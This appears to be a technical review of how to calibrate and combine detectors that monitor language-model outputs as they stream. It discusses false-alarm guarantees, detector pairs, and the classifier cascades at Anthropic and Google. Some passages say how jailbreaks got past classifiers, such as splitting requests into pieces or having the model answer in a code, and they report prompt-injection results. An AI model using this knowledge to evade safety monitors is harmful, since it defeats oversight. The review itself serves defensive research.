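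The simple threshold fires as soon as one score is bad enough, while e-valuator may wait for more evidence. That probably explains much of the difference in timing. Some of it may come from Schirmer and colleagues averaging alarm position only over the unsafe cases that each rule caught. A rule that also catches some difficult cases near the end will have a later average, even if it flags the easy cases just as early.

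On mathematics, the two studies differ on which rule is faster. Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator needed 5.5 steps on average at a 30% target, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives, but they used a different model to write the solutions than the other study did, and an older one to score them. Accumulating evidence should help most when single scores are unreliable. The results on harmful content fit this, though two datasets are too few to settle the question. The simple thresholds did best on FineHarm, where the monitor had been trained on data from the same source. E-valuator caught more on the red-teaming conversations, where Llama Guard's scores separated safe from unsafe cases less well.

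The quality of the scores mattered more than the alarm rule. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the lowest probability that Mistral-7B gave to any token in a step of its own solution. At a target of about 30% false alarms, the rules caught around half of the incorrect solutions with this signal and more than 90% with the separate scoring model. Random alarms on 30% of solutions would catch 30% of the incorrect ones. Token probabilities may do even worse on harmful content, because a model can assign high probability to each token while it writes dangerous instructions. The guarantee limits false alarms even when the signal is poor, so meeting the target does not show that a detector is useful.

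### How many safe answers calibration needs

Both guarantees need a minimum number of safe examples, n, before the detector may raise any alarm. The average guarantee requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε even when k = 0. The strict guarantee requires n ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε) under the exact calculation. The table uses δ = 5%.

| False-alarm target | Average guarantee | Strict guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
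| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimums, the detector cannot flag any calibration answer, so the safe answer with the highest score sets the threshold. One unusual safe answer could then raise the threshold enough for the detector to miss many unsafe answers. A stable threshold therefore requires several times the minimum number of calibration answers. Services where harm is rare may need a false-alarm target near 0.1%. FineHarm's test set has roughly 1,600 benign answers, which is enough for the average guarantee at that level but not for the strict one.

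The examples must also be independent. Twenty prefixes of one answer count as one example, and translations and paraphrases of the same answer are not independent either. Gao encountered this limit with an agent that operates a business website. The calibration data included many recorded actions but only 23 independent safe task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% target. No valid threshold existed, so the detector raised no alarms, and reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have made this look like a success.

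### When a threshold fails in use

Gao set thresholds for probes in four settings, using the strict guarantee with 95% confidence, and then tested them on new cases. The first probe recognises requests where a mistake would have serious consequences, and the second predicts whether a model will refuse. The third is tested on AgentDojo and predicts whether an agent will obey instructions planted in the text its tools return. The fourth predicts whether the website agent will fail at its task. The table gives false alarms first and coverage second.

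| Setting | AUROC | Safe calibration cases | Target 5% | Target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 69 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 372 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 100 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| Website agent | 0.874 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The false-alarm rate stayed within the target in the first two settings but was almost twice the 10% target on AgentDojo, where 14 of 75 safe cases triggered alarms. When Gao combined the probe with a text-based detector, the rate was 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test cases involved different user tasks but used the same benchmark, agent and probe. A threshold calibrated on one set of tasks may therefore produce too many false alarms on a similar set.

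The AgentDojo results also show that a detector can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. A second probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target. This can happen when a few safe cases get extremely high scores. With 100 safe calibration cases, the strict guarantee at 5% allows the detector to flag only one of them. If two of them score above every unsafe case, the threshold has to be so high that the detector catches no unsafe cases, even though the AUROC could be as high as 0.98.

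These AgentDojo results concern repeated attempts rather than repeated checks of one answer. The agent tried each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case. The test also had only 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The coverage figures are therefore imprecise, and none of the rates can be applied directly to a chat service.

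A false-alarm rate that meets its target on average can still be high for some users. If half of the safe answers get five checks, half get twenty, and the checks err independently, a threshold that stops 5% of all safe answers stops about 2% of the short ones and 8% of the long ones. False-alarm rates can also vary by subject. On AgentDojo, both of the text-based detector's false alarms at the 5% target were on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. It wrongly flagged 14% of safe Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of safe cases overall. Two alarms are weak evidence of a pattern, but a provider with enough safe examples from every group could calibrate each group separately.

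The calibration also applies only to the schedule and software the provider used for it. If the provider switches from checking every 32 tokens to checking every token, the old threshold may stop more safe answers. A new generating model can write longer answers or change the activations that a probe reads. After either change, the provider has to collect the highest score from each answer again, using safe answers that resemble the new traffic, before it can rely on the target.

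## When do two detectors together beat the better one alone?

A provider can run a prefix-only detector while the model writes and a full-output detector on the finished answer. Using both can catch more unsafe answers, but it can also stop more safe ones. The pair is more accurate than the better detector alone only if the other detector catches unsafe answers that the better one misses, and adds fewer false alarms than lowering the better detector's threshold to catch as many would.

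### Why an ideal full-output detector gains no accuracy

Anything that a prefix-only detector works out from the prompt x and the prefix, a full-output detector could work out too, because it reads the same text and more. If S is the prefix-only detector's score and y is the complete answer, then

P(unsafe | x, y, S) = P(unsafe | x, y).

An ideal full-output detector already computes the right-hand side exactly, so S adds nothing. Any rule that combines the two detectors uses only the prompt and the complete answer, so it cannot be more accurate than the best possible judgment based on them. It can be less accurate, because an early alarm is final. If the prefix-only detector stops an answer that the ideal detector would have passed, the pair raises one more false alarm without catching any more unsafe answers.

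Real detectors fall short of this ideal, so a second one can help if it makes different errors. The two may also read different inputs. For example, the output detector in the original Constitutional Classifiers reads the answer without the prompt, so a prefix-only detector that also reads the prompt has information the output detector lacks.

An early alarm can also reduce exposure without catching any additional answers. Suppose a service shows text immediately and withdraws flagged answers at the end. If it produces 100 unsafe answers with 150 unsafe tokens each, users can see all 15,000 unsafe tokens when only a full-output detector is running. If a prefix-only detector stops 80 of the answers after 20 unsafe tokens each, users see 80 × 20 + 20 × 150 = 4,600, even if the full-output detector would have caught the same 80. If the service instead holds every answer until the final check,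 early alarms save only the computation needed to generate the rest of those answers, and the case for using both detectors depends almost entirely on accuracy.

### Three rules for combining two detectors

Under the "either" rule, the service flags an answer if at least one detector raises an alarm. Under the "both" rule, it flags the answer only if the two agree. The third rule adds the scores with weights and applies one threshold:

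alarm ⇔ w · s_early + (1 − w) · s_full ≥ η.

The rules differ in when they can reach a decision.

| Rule | When it can stop an answer | When it can clear an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Either | At the first alarm, which may come early | Only after the final check |
| Both | Only after the final check | Once the early detector has finished its checks without an alarm |
| Weighted score | Usually after the final check | Usually after the final check |

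The weighted rule can sometimes decide sooner. Suppose the early detector scores the answer once, at token 50, both scores lie between 0 and 1, w is 0.6 and η is 0.5. An early score of 0.9 contributes 0.54, which is enough for an alarm whatever the full-output detector's score. An early score of 0.1 contributes 0.06, and the full-output score can add at most 0.40, so the service can clear the answer at token 50. If the early score is between about 0.17 and 0.83, the service has to wait for the full-output score. If w were 0.4, no early score could trigger an alarm on its own.

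A weighted score can also flag an answer that both detectors score as moderately suspicious but neither would flag alone. However, a low score from one detector can cancel a correct alarm from the other, which cannot happen when an alarm from either detector is enough to flag the answer.

Taking the larger of two detectors' scores can work worse than using one detector alone if the scores are on different scales. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines a network intrusion detector that takes the larger of two signals after multiplying one of them by 0.25. On one test dataset, the unscaled signal alone had an AUROC 0.30 higher than the combination, which ranked cases little better than chance. Taking the larger score is equivalent to flagging a case when either score passes a single shared threshold, so the worse signal can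 determine most of the ranking. Setting a separate threshold for each detector avoids this problem.

### The fair rival

Suppose a prefix-only detector catches 80% of unsafe answers, a full-output detector catches 90%, and 75% are caught by both. For 100 unsafe answers, the counts are:

| | Full-output detector catches | Full-output detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-only detector catches | 75 | 5 | 80 |
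| Prefix-only detector misses | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The either rule catches 75 + 5 + 15 = 95, and the both rule catches 75.

Suppose also that each detector flags 1% of safe answers by mistake. If an answer is stopped when either detector flags it, the pair will stop between 1% and 2% of safe answers, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. If the total is 2%, comparing the pair's 95% detection rate with the full-output detector's 90% is unfair, because the full-output detector would also catch more unsafe answers if it were allowed to stop 2% of safe ones.

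A fair comparison therefore sets the pair against the full-output detector alone, with its threshold lowered until it also has a 2% false alarm rate. If the full-output detector then catches 93% of unsafe answers, the pair is two points better, at 95%. If it catches 96%, the pair is one point worse, and the provider would do better to lower the threshold than to add a detector.

The provider can also keep the total false-alarm rate at 1% by splitting that limit between the two detectors. If the full-output detector is much better, the best split may give it nearly all of the permitted false alarms.

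The both rule suits detectors that flag the same unsafe answers but different safe ones. If the detectors never flag the same safe answer, the rule raises no false alarms, and the provider can lower both thresholds to catch some of the unsafe answers it would otherwise miss.

Which single detector the pair should be compared with also depends on the deadline. If an alarm must come by token 50 and no answer ends before then, only the prefix-only detector can catch anything in time, and in the pair it is allowed a false-alarm rate of 1% out of the total 2%. With the full 2%, the same detector alone would catch at least as many unsafe answers by token 50, and probably more. Adding a full-output detector can therefore increase the share of unsafe answers caught by the end, but not the share caught by a deadline before the answer ends.

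### Why overlap in misses decides the result

The either rule improves coverage only on answers that the full-output detector misses. In the example, the full-output detector misses ten answers, and the prefix-only detector catches five of them. If the prefix-only detector catches a share r of the full-output detector's misses, the pair's coverage is 90% + 10% · r.

The next table keeps the two detectors' own coverage at 80% and 90% and changes only the overlap.

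| Caught by both | r | Caught by either | Against a rival at 93% | Against a rival at 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 90% | Loses | Loses |
| 77% | 30% | 93% | Ties | Loses |
| 75% | 50% | 95% | Wins | Loses |
| 74% | 60% | 96% | Wins | Ties |
| 72% | 80% | 98% | Wins | Wins |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | Wins | Wins |

The prefix-only detector catches 80% of all unsafe answers. If the two detectors missed answers independently, it would also catch 80% of the unsafe answers that the full-output detector misses, and the pair would catch 98% in total. The pair actually catches 95%, so a provider that assumed independence would wrongly choose it over a rival that catches 96%.

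A modest correlation is enough to produce this error. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard formula for the share of unsafe cases that get past two safeguards. If the detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With miss rates of 20% and 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. The example's joint miss rate of 5% corresponds to ρ = 0.25. A correlation of only 0.25 therefore makes joint misses 2.5 times as common as they would be if the two detectors' misses were independent.

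Two detectors that work in unrelated ways can still miss many of the same answers, because some answers are hard for any detector. Suppose 80 of the 100 unsafe answers are easy and 20 are hard. On the easy ones, the prefix-only detector misses 10 and the full-output detector misses none. On the hard ones, each detector misses 10, independently of the other, so both miss about 5. In total, the prefix-only detector misses 20, the full-output detector misses 10, and both miss about 5, as in the example, even though their errors are independent within each group.

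### Detectors that catch what the other misses

Two detectors can work well together when they read different evidence. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank positions and fill in many at once instead of writing from left to right. Such a model computes activations for the answer's positions before it chooses any words. The team trained one linear probe on the prompt's activations and another on the blank answer's activations, then compared the probes with two combinations.

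The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, averaged over nine test sets, and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that received a refusal. The models refused some of those harmless prompts even without a detector.

| Method | LLaDA-8B, harmful answers | LLaDA-8B, harmless prompts refused | Dream-7B, harmful answers | Dream-7B, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
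| No detector | 63.3% | 12.2% | 44.3% | 28.3% |
| Prompt probe | 11.3% | 12.2% | 20.3% | 28.3% |
| Early response probe | 11.6% | 20.0% | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| Either | 3.7% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 32.8% |
| Weighted score | 3.3% | 15.6% | 13.2% | 33.3% |

On LLaDA-8B, each probe alone let through about 11%, while the either rule let through less than 4%. The probes had different weaknesses. On one jailbreak designed for diffusion models, 63% of attempts succeeded against the prompt probe and 6% against the response probe. On another jailbreak, the figures were 2% and 30%.

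The weighted score did slightly better than the either rule on average and refused fewer harmless prompts. It did worse on the jailbreak designed for diffusion models, where 8.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 6.3% under the either rule. A low score from the prompt probe probably cancelled some of the response probe's correct alarms.

Hazimeh and colleagues chose the weight and threshold on validation data and kept them fixed for the tests, but they did not compare the weighted score with the prompt probe at the same false-alarm rate. On LLaDA-8B, the weighted score refused six more of the 180 XSTest prompts than the prompt probe did (3.3 percentage points). With a threshold low enough to refuse six more prompts, the prompt probe might also have stopped more attacks.

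The average improvement also depends heavily on one test set, a jailbreak designed for diffusion models. The weighted score lowered the attack success rate by eight percentage points compared with the prompt probe, and about six of those points came from that set. On the other eight sets, the rate fell from 4.8% to 2.7%, so a service that never faces that jailbreak would gain much less. Both probes also run before the model has written anything. The study therefore shows that two early signals can complement each other, but not whether an early check and a check of the complete answer would.

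Robot monitoring is a second case. *ReAP* uses a detector that judges the current camera images and a predictor that judges where the robot's next planned movements will lead. The predictor can respond while everything still looks normal, and the detector can recognise a failure that has already happened, such as a cup tipping over. The table counts the alarms and shows how they overlap on robots controlled by two models, OpenVLA and π₀, at one threshold setting.

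| Alarm from | OpenVLA, failed runs | OpenVLA, successful runs | π₀, failed runs | π₀, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 60 | 90 |

On OpenVLA, the predictor alone caught 58 of the 75 failures (77%) and the detector alone caught 45 (60%). The either rule caught 62 (83%), well below the 91% expected if the two were independent. On π₀, it caught 85%, also well below the expected 93 or 94%. In both cases, the pair caught more failures than the better of the two alone.

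Adding the detector to the predictor on OpenVLA caught four more failures but interrupted eight more successful runs. Adding the predictor to the detector on π₀ also caught four more failures but interrupted only one more successful run. The π₀ pair looks worthwhile, but on OpenVLA, the predictor alone with a lower threshold might do better than the pair. The counts are not enough to confirm this because they cover only one threshold per branch.

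The either rule also gave earlier alarms on OpenVLA, on average 33% of the way through a run, compared with 53% for the both rule. These figures are averaged over several threshold settings and count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. In one of the four settings tested, however, the either rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.785, lower than the both rule's 0.802 and lower than each branch alone. It would still be the better choice there if stopping early prevented enough damage.

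### When a second detector adds little

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the common advice to protect a model with several layers of safeguards. Their seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, a small open language model, included two text filters, two probes, a cautionary system prompt and a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded.

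For pairs that did not include the guard model, these records had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. This is weak evidence of shared blind spots, because two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. The highest pair was only 0.03 above that, well within the variation between runs. Much of the correlation came from some requests being easier to exploit than others. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for that, the average fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

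They then attacked combinations of safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded, so lower is better. The third column counts a request only if it had succeeded against every safeguard in the combination when each was tested separately.

| Safeguards | Stronger or strongest member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
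| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| One probe and the system prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| One text filter and a check on altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger detector alone, although the separate tests had predicted an improvement of six or seven points for each pair.

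Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance can explain much of it. An attack that succeeds in one run may fail in the next, even with no safeguard present. On the unprotected model, 74% of requests succeeded in a typical run. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the formula above implies that about 67% would succeed in both runs. Counting only the requests that succeed in both would therefore lower the success rate by about seven points, which would look like a protective effect even without a safeguard.

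The pairs also included weak detectors. When every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786, while the two text filters blocked none and seven, and the two probes blocked none and 30. A detector that almost never fires on such prompts can catch little that its partner misses. The results are therefore weak evidence about pairing two strong detectors, or about pairing a check on the partial answer with a check on the complete one.

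The overlap between detectors depends on the test data. Under a second kind of attack, the share of requests that got past the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, while the share that got past each of the other safeguards fell. A provider that measured overlap only on the first attack would conclude that the other safeguards hardly matter, and would not know what they could add under the second.

A strong detector also leaves less for another to catch. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests how well classifiers detect changes in the data that a deployed safety classifier receives. The best classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and a third classifier added nothing. The two extra detections may overstate the benefit of a pair, because the test kept each classifier's threshold fixed and let total false alarms rise.

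### False alarms accumulate across detectors

Running several detectors creates more chances for a false alarm, just as checking one answer repeatedly does. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes seven detectors for fraud in payments made by AI agents. With each detector set to send 10% of legitimate traffic to human review, the seven together sent 47%. If their false alarms had been independent, the total would have been 52%, so the overlap between detectors lowered it by only about five percentage points.

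Srivastava and Paul instead set the threshold on the system's combined score, so that the whole system would flag at most 10% of legitimate sessions. It then flagged 6.5% of them in the main test, and 7.6% and 7.2% in two repetitions with newly generated data. This solved the review problem but left the system no better than chance at detecting eight of the 20 kinds of fraud.

Two detectors together can raise too many false alarms even when their errors are only weakly correlated. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) compares two automatic evaluators that judged whether 720 AI replies showed a certain behaviour. The better evaluator missed 64 of the 225 replies that did, and the other caught 37 of those 64. The correlation between their errors was only 0.10. But flagging a reply whenever either evaluator flagged it raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 25.3%, so the 37 extra catches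 came with about 123 extra false alarms. To tell whether the pair is better, we would need to know how many replies the better evaluator alone would catch at a 25.3% false-alarm rate, which the low correlation does not show.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports the same result for detectors of malicious software packages. Adding a noisy tool to a good one, and flagging a package if either tool did, caught 665 more malicious packages but flagged 6,015 more harmless ones, so precision fell from 97% to 50%. The noisy tool was more useful when it was paired with a different strong tool and both had to flag a package, because the packages that both flagged were almost always malicious.

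Safeguards that change the model's behaviour can also cause refusals together that none of them causes alone, which cannot happen with two detectors that only read the same text. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, 60 of 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one of seven safeguards when each ran separately. When all seven ran together, 83 prompts were refused, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. This can happen because two of the safeguards alter the model's input.

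### A fair test for a pair

A provider can find out whether a pair is worthwhile with a collection of labelled safe and unsafe answers, scored by both detectors. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the answers into a tuning set and a test set, keeping all answers to the same prompt together.
2. Choose a deadline and a limit on false alarms per answer, such as 2% of safe answers by the end of the answer.
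3. On the tuning set, find the thresholds with which the pair catches the most unsafe answers within that limit. Set each detector alone to the same limit, and keep the one that catches more as the rival.
4. On the test set, confirm that the pair and the rival raise about the same number of false alarms. Then count the unsafe answers that only one of them catches before the deadline.

A separate test set is essential because tuning favors the pair. The pair can be set so that the second detector never fires, so on the tuning set the best pair always does at least as well as the better detector alone. It may do better there only because the extra threshold fits a few unusual answers.

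Suppose the test set has 500 unsafe answers, with these results:

| | Rival catches | Rival misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pair catches | 453 | 22 |
| Pair misses | 12 | 13 |

The pair catches 475 answers (95%) and the rival 465 (93%). They differ on 34 answers, of which the pair catches 22 and the rival 12, and only these answers help to show which is better. If the two were equally good, each of these answers would be equally likely to be caught by either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for the pair. With four times as many answers and the same proportions, the split would be 88 to 48, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

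The pair misses 12 answers that the single detector catches, because the pair's full-output detector has to use a stricter threshold to leave room for the other detector's false alarms. Counting only the second detector's extra catches would hide these losses.

Unique catches should also be counted separately for each kind of unsafe answer. If most of the 22 come from one jailbreak, as with the diffusion models, the second detector's value depends on how often attackers use that jailbreak against the service.

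## How do working systems divide the job between early and complete checks?

Running two detectors on every answer takes a lot of compute when one of them is a large language model. Anthropic and Google have therefore built cascades, in which a detector that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. In Anthropic's system, both detectors run while the model is still writing. Runway, a company that makes video generators, also checks the video once it is complete.

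### What a cascade costs

Let c₁ be the cost of running the cheap detector on one answer, c₂ the cost of running the costlier one, and q the share of answers that the cheap detector passes on. Then

average cost = c₁ + q · c₂.

If the first detector uses 1 unit of compute per answer, the second uses 100, and 5% of answers go on to the second, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per answer, compared with 100 if the second detector checked every answer. The second detector accounts for five of the six units, so the provider saves the most compute by passing on fewer answers. If a wave of attacks raised the share passed on to 20%, the average would rise to 21 units.

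A less confident first stage saves much less compute. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) paired a detector of 147 million parameters with YuFeng-XGuard, which has 8 billion, and sent the larger detector every case in which the smaller one's confidence was below a threshold. On PolyGuard, a multilingual test set, a threshold of 95% sent on 35% of the answers and gave an F1 of 65.0. A threshold of 99% raised F1 to 70.2 but sent on 58% of the answers. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, these two settings use about 37% and 60% as much as running YuFeng-XGuard on everything. The share sent on (q) would probably be lower on an ordinary service, because test sets contain far more unsafe and difficult cases than real traffic does.

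A cascade can't catch harmful answers that the first detector misses, because the second detector never reads them. Suppose the first detector flags 90 of 100 harmful answers, and the second catches 95% of those it reads. The cascade then catches about 86, and even a perfect second detector would catch only 90. The provider can raise that limit by lowering the first detector's threshold, since a false alarm there only triggers an extra check, as with the video guard described earlier.

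### Anthropic's baseline from 2025

The original Constitutional Classifiers used one detector to read every prompt and another to read every answer as the model wrote it, so they were not a cascade. Sharma and colleagues tested this system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods left out of its training. The guarded model refused 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000.

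The best-known human test of the 2025 system used a different prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, by the team's estimate. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary of the company's work, reports that a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak.

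In the prototype, the prompt classifier accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On a sample of the participants' attacks, 14% succeeded against a model that had only its safety training, 2% succeeded when the prompt classifier was added, and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers. During the test, a programming error outside the classifiers let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised its alarm, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error. The alarm position measured in a laboratory therefore matches the amount of text a user receives only if the surrounding software stops the output immediately.

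### Reading the answer together with its prompt

Further testing showed that separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer can miss attacks that depend on both. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces that the prompt classifier did not recognise, or have the model answer in a code that only the prompt explained. Such disguises often make the model less capable. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Because the size of the loss varied, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that weaken the model less.

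*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads both the prompt and the answer. It scores the prompt alone first, then scores the prompt and the answer so far after each new batch of tokens. It needed no new training method, because the existing prompt classifiers also worked well on exchanges. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model had to read the answers.

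To reduce that compute, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It used about a third as much compute and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the formula gives 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share the team reports. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, mainly because of a newer and better-engineered main classifier, which would have cut compute to a third by itself. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

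### How the probe and the larger classifier share the work

The final version uses the linear probe described earlier, which costs almost nothing to run, as its first stage. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score.

In a system that stops an answer when the final score is above 0, consider two cases where the classifier gives −2. If the probe gives 1, the final score is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, and the answer continues. If the probe gives 3, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, and the answer stops. In a plain cascade, both answers would continue because only the classifier's score would count at the second stage. Combining the scores lets the system use whatever the probe detects that the classifier does not. In an offline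 test, a similar cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, at about a hundredth of the cost.

Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the second stage checked about 5,500, and the system let about 5,450 of those continue. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged at that threshold would have blocked more than a hundred times as many.

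Both stages run during generation, so the system divides the job between a check that uses little compute and one that uses more, and both read the same unfinished text. The check that uses more compute can stop an answer before it is complete but, unlike a full-output detector, cannot use the ending.

### What the red-teaming results support

The table compares the four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Compute is given relative to the team's own build of the older design.

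| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The compute saving is large and fits the formula. Running the newer main classifier on everything would have taken about 50 on this scale, and 5.5% of 50 is 2.75, not far from the reported 3.5. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because the second classifier costs the same whichever model it checks.

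The evidence on robustness is weaker. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it had only one in 198,000 attempts. At the rate found for the cascade of two classifiers, that many attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time, so the results do not show that the probe made the system harder to break. There is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together does. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for separate classifiers, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour less than 5% of the time. This comparison is also rough, because the team changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between rounds.

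No participant found a universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme for the cascade of two classifiers also found none, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

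The improvement in refusals also depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the newer build of the same two-part design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Most of the 87% drop therefore came from changes other than the cascade, or from differences in measurement, since the 2025 figure used a small sample and a different set of rules. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

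Anthropic produced all of these figures itself. Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, and the attackers came from outside the company, but Anthropic chose the questions, graded the answers with language models and measured the traffic. In the offline tests, the team counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point. Some harmful text may have come before the flag, so those tests may understate how often an attack would succeed.

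### Two thresholds in Google's cascade

Anthropic's probe can only let an exchange continue or ask for a second opinion. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a cascade from Google DeepMind in which the probe can also reach a harmful verdict by itself. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- a score of τ₁ or less means safe;
- a score of τ₂ or more means harmful;
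- Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, decides the cases in between.

The detector looks for requests to help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from legitimate work because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions. To choose the thresholds, the provider can start by sending every test case to the language model. The provider then stops sending the cases with the lowest probe scores, one at a time, labels them safe, and records how the total error changes. It does the same from the top, labeling the highest-scoring cases harmful. The choices at the two ends do not affect each other, so the provider can always take the step that adds the least error for each language model call it avoids.

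Some of these steps reduce the error, so a cascade can have a lower error than the language model alone. Suppose the 900 lowest-scoring prompts include one attack. The language model catches it but wrongly flags three harmless prompts, while the probe labels all 900 safe. If a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss, the language model's error is 30 and the probe's is 1. Leaving these prompts to the probe therefore lowers the error and saves 900 calls to the language model.

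Kramár and colleagues use a similar weighting, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. By this measure, Flash alone had an error of 2.04%. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. Past a certain point, passing more cases to Flash made the error rise again.

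The cost advantage is much more certain than the accuracy advantage. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, and the team chose the best point on the curve using the test results, which slightly favours the cascade. The share of prompts passed on to Flash is also unclear, since the paper gives both 8% and about 3%. If every prompt cost the same to check, the cascade would cost about a twelfth or a thirty-third as much as Flash. The figure of a fiftieth may refer to a different setting, or the prompts that Flash received may have been shorter than average. The company again made these measurements itself, on data it had collected, although the work did inform the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

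The cascade reads only prompts, so the study does not test it on answers as they are generated. The upper threshold would clearly help there, because the probe could stop an obviously harmful answer without waiting for the slower language model. But any safe answer that the probe scored above that threshold would also be stopped, without a second check. Repeated checks would also require more computation, because the share of safe answers sent to the language model at least once would grow with each check, just as false alarms do.

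### Runway's check of the complete video

*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system Runway designed for video models that show their output as they generate it. With the company's other models, classifiers check the finished video before the user sees it. That isn't possible with live generation, so Runway divides the work into three checks. The first screens the user's prompt and any images. The second takes frames from the stream and stops the stream if a frame contains prohibited content. The third examines the complete video before the user can download or share it.

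Runway keeps the third check because a frame can look harmless by itself and still be a problem in the context of the whole video. This is the reverse of the earlier example of the quoted fraudulent email, where later text showed that an alarming passage was harmless.

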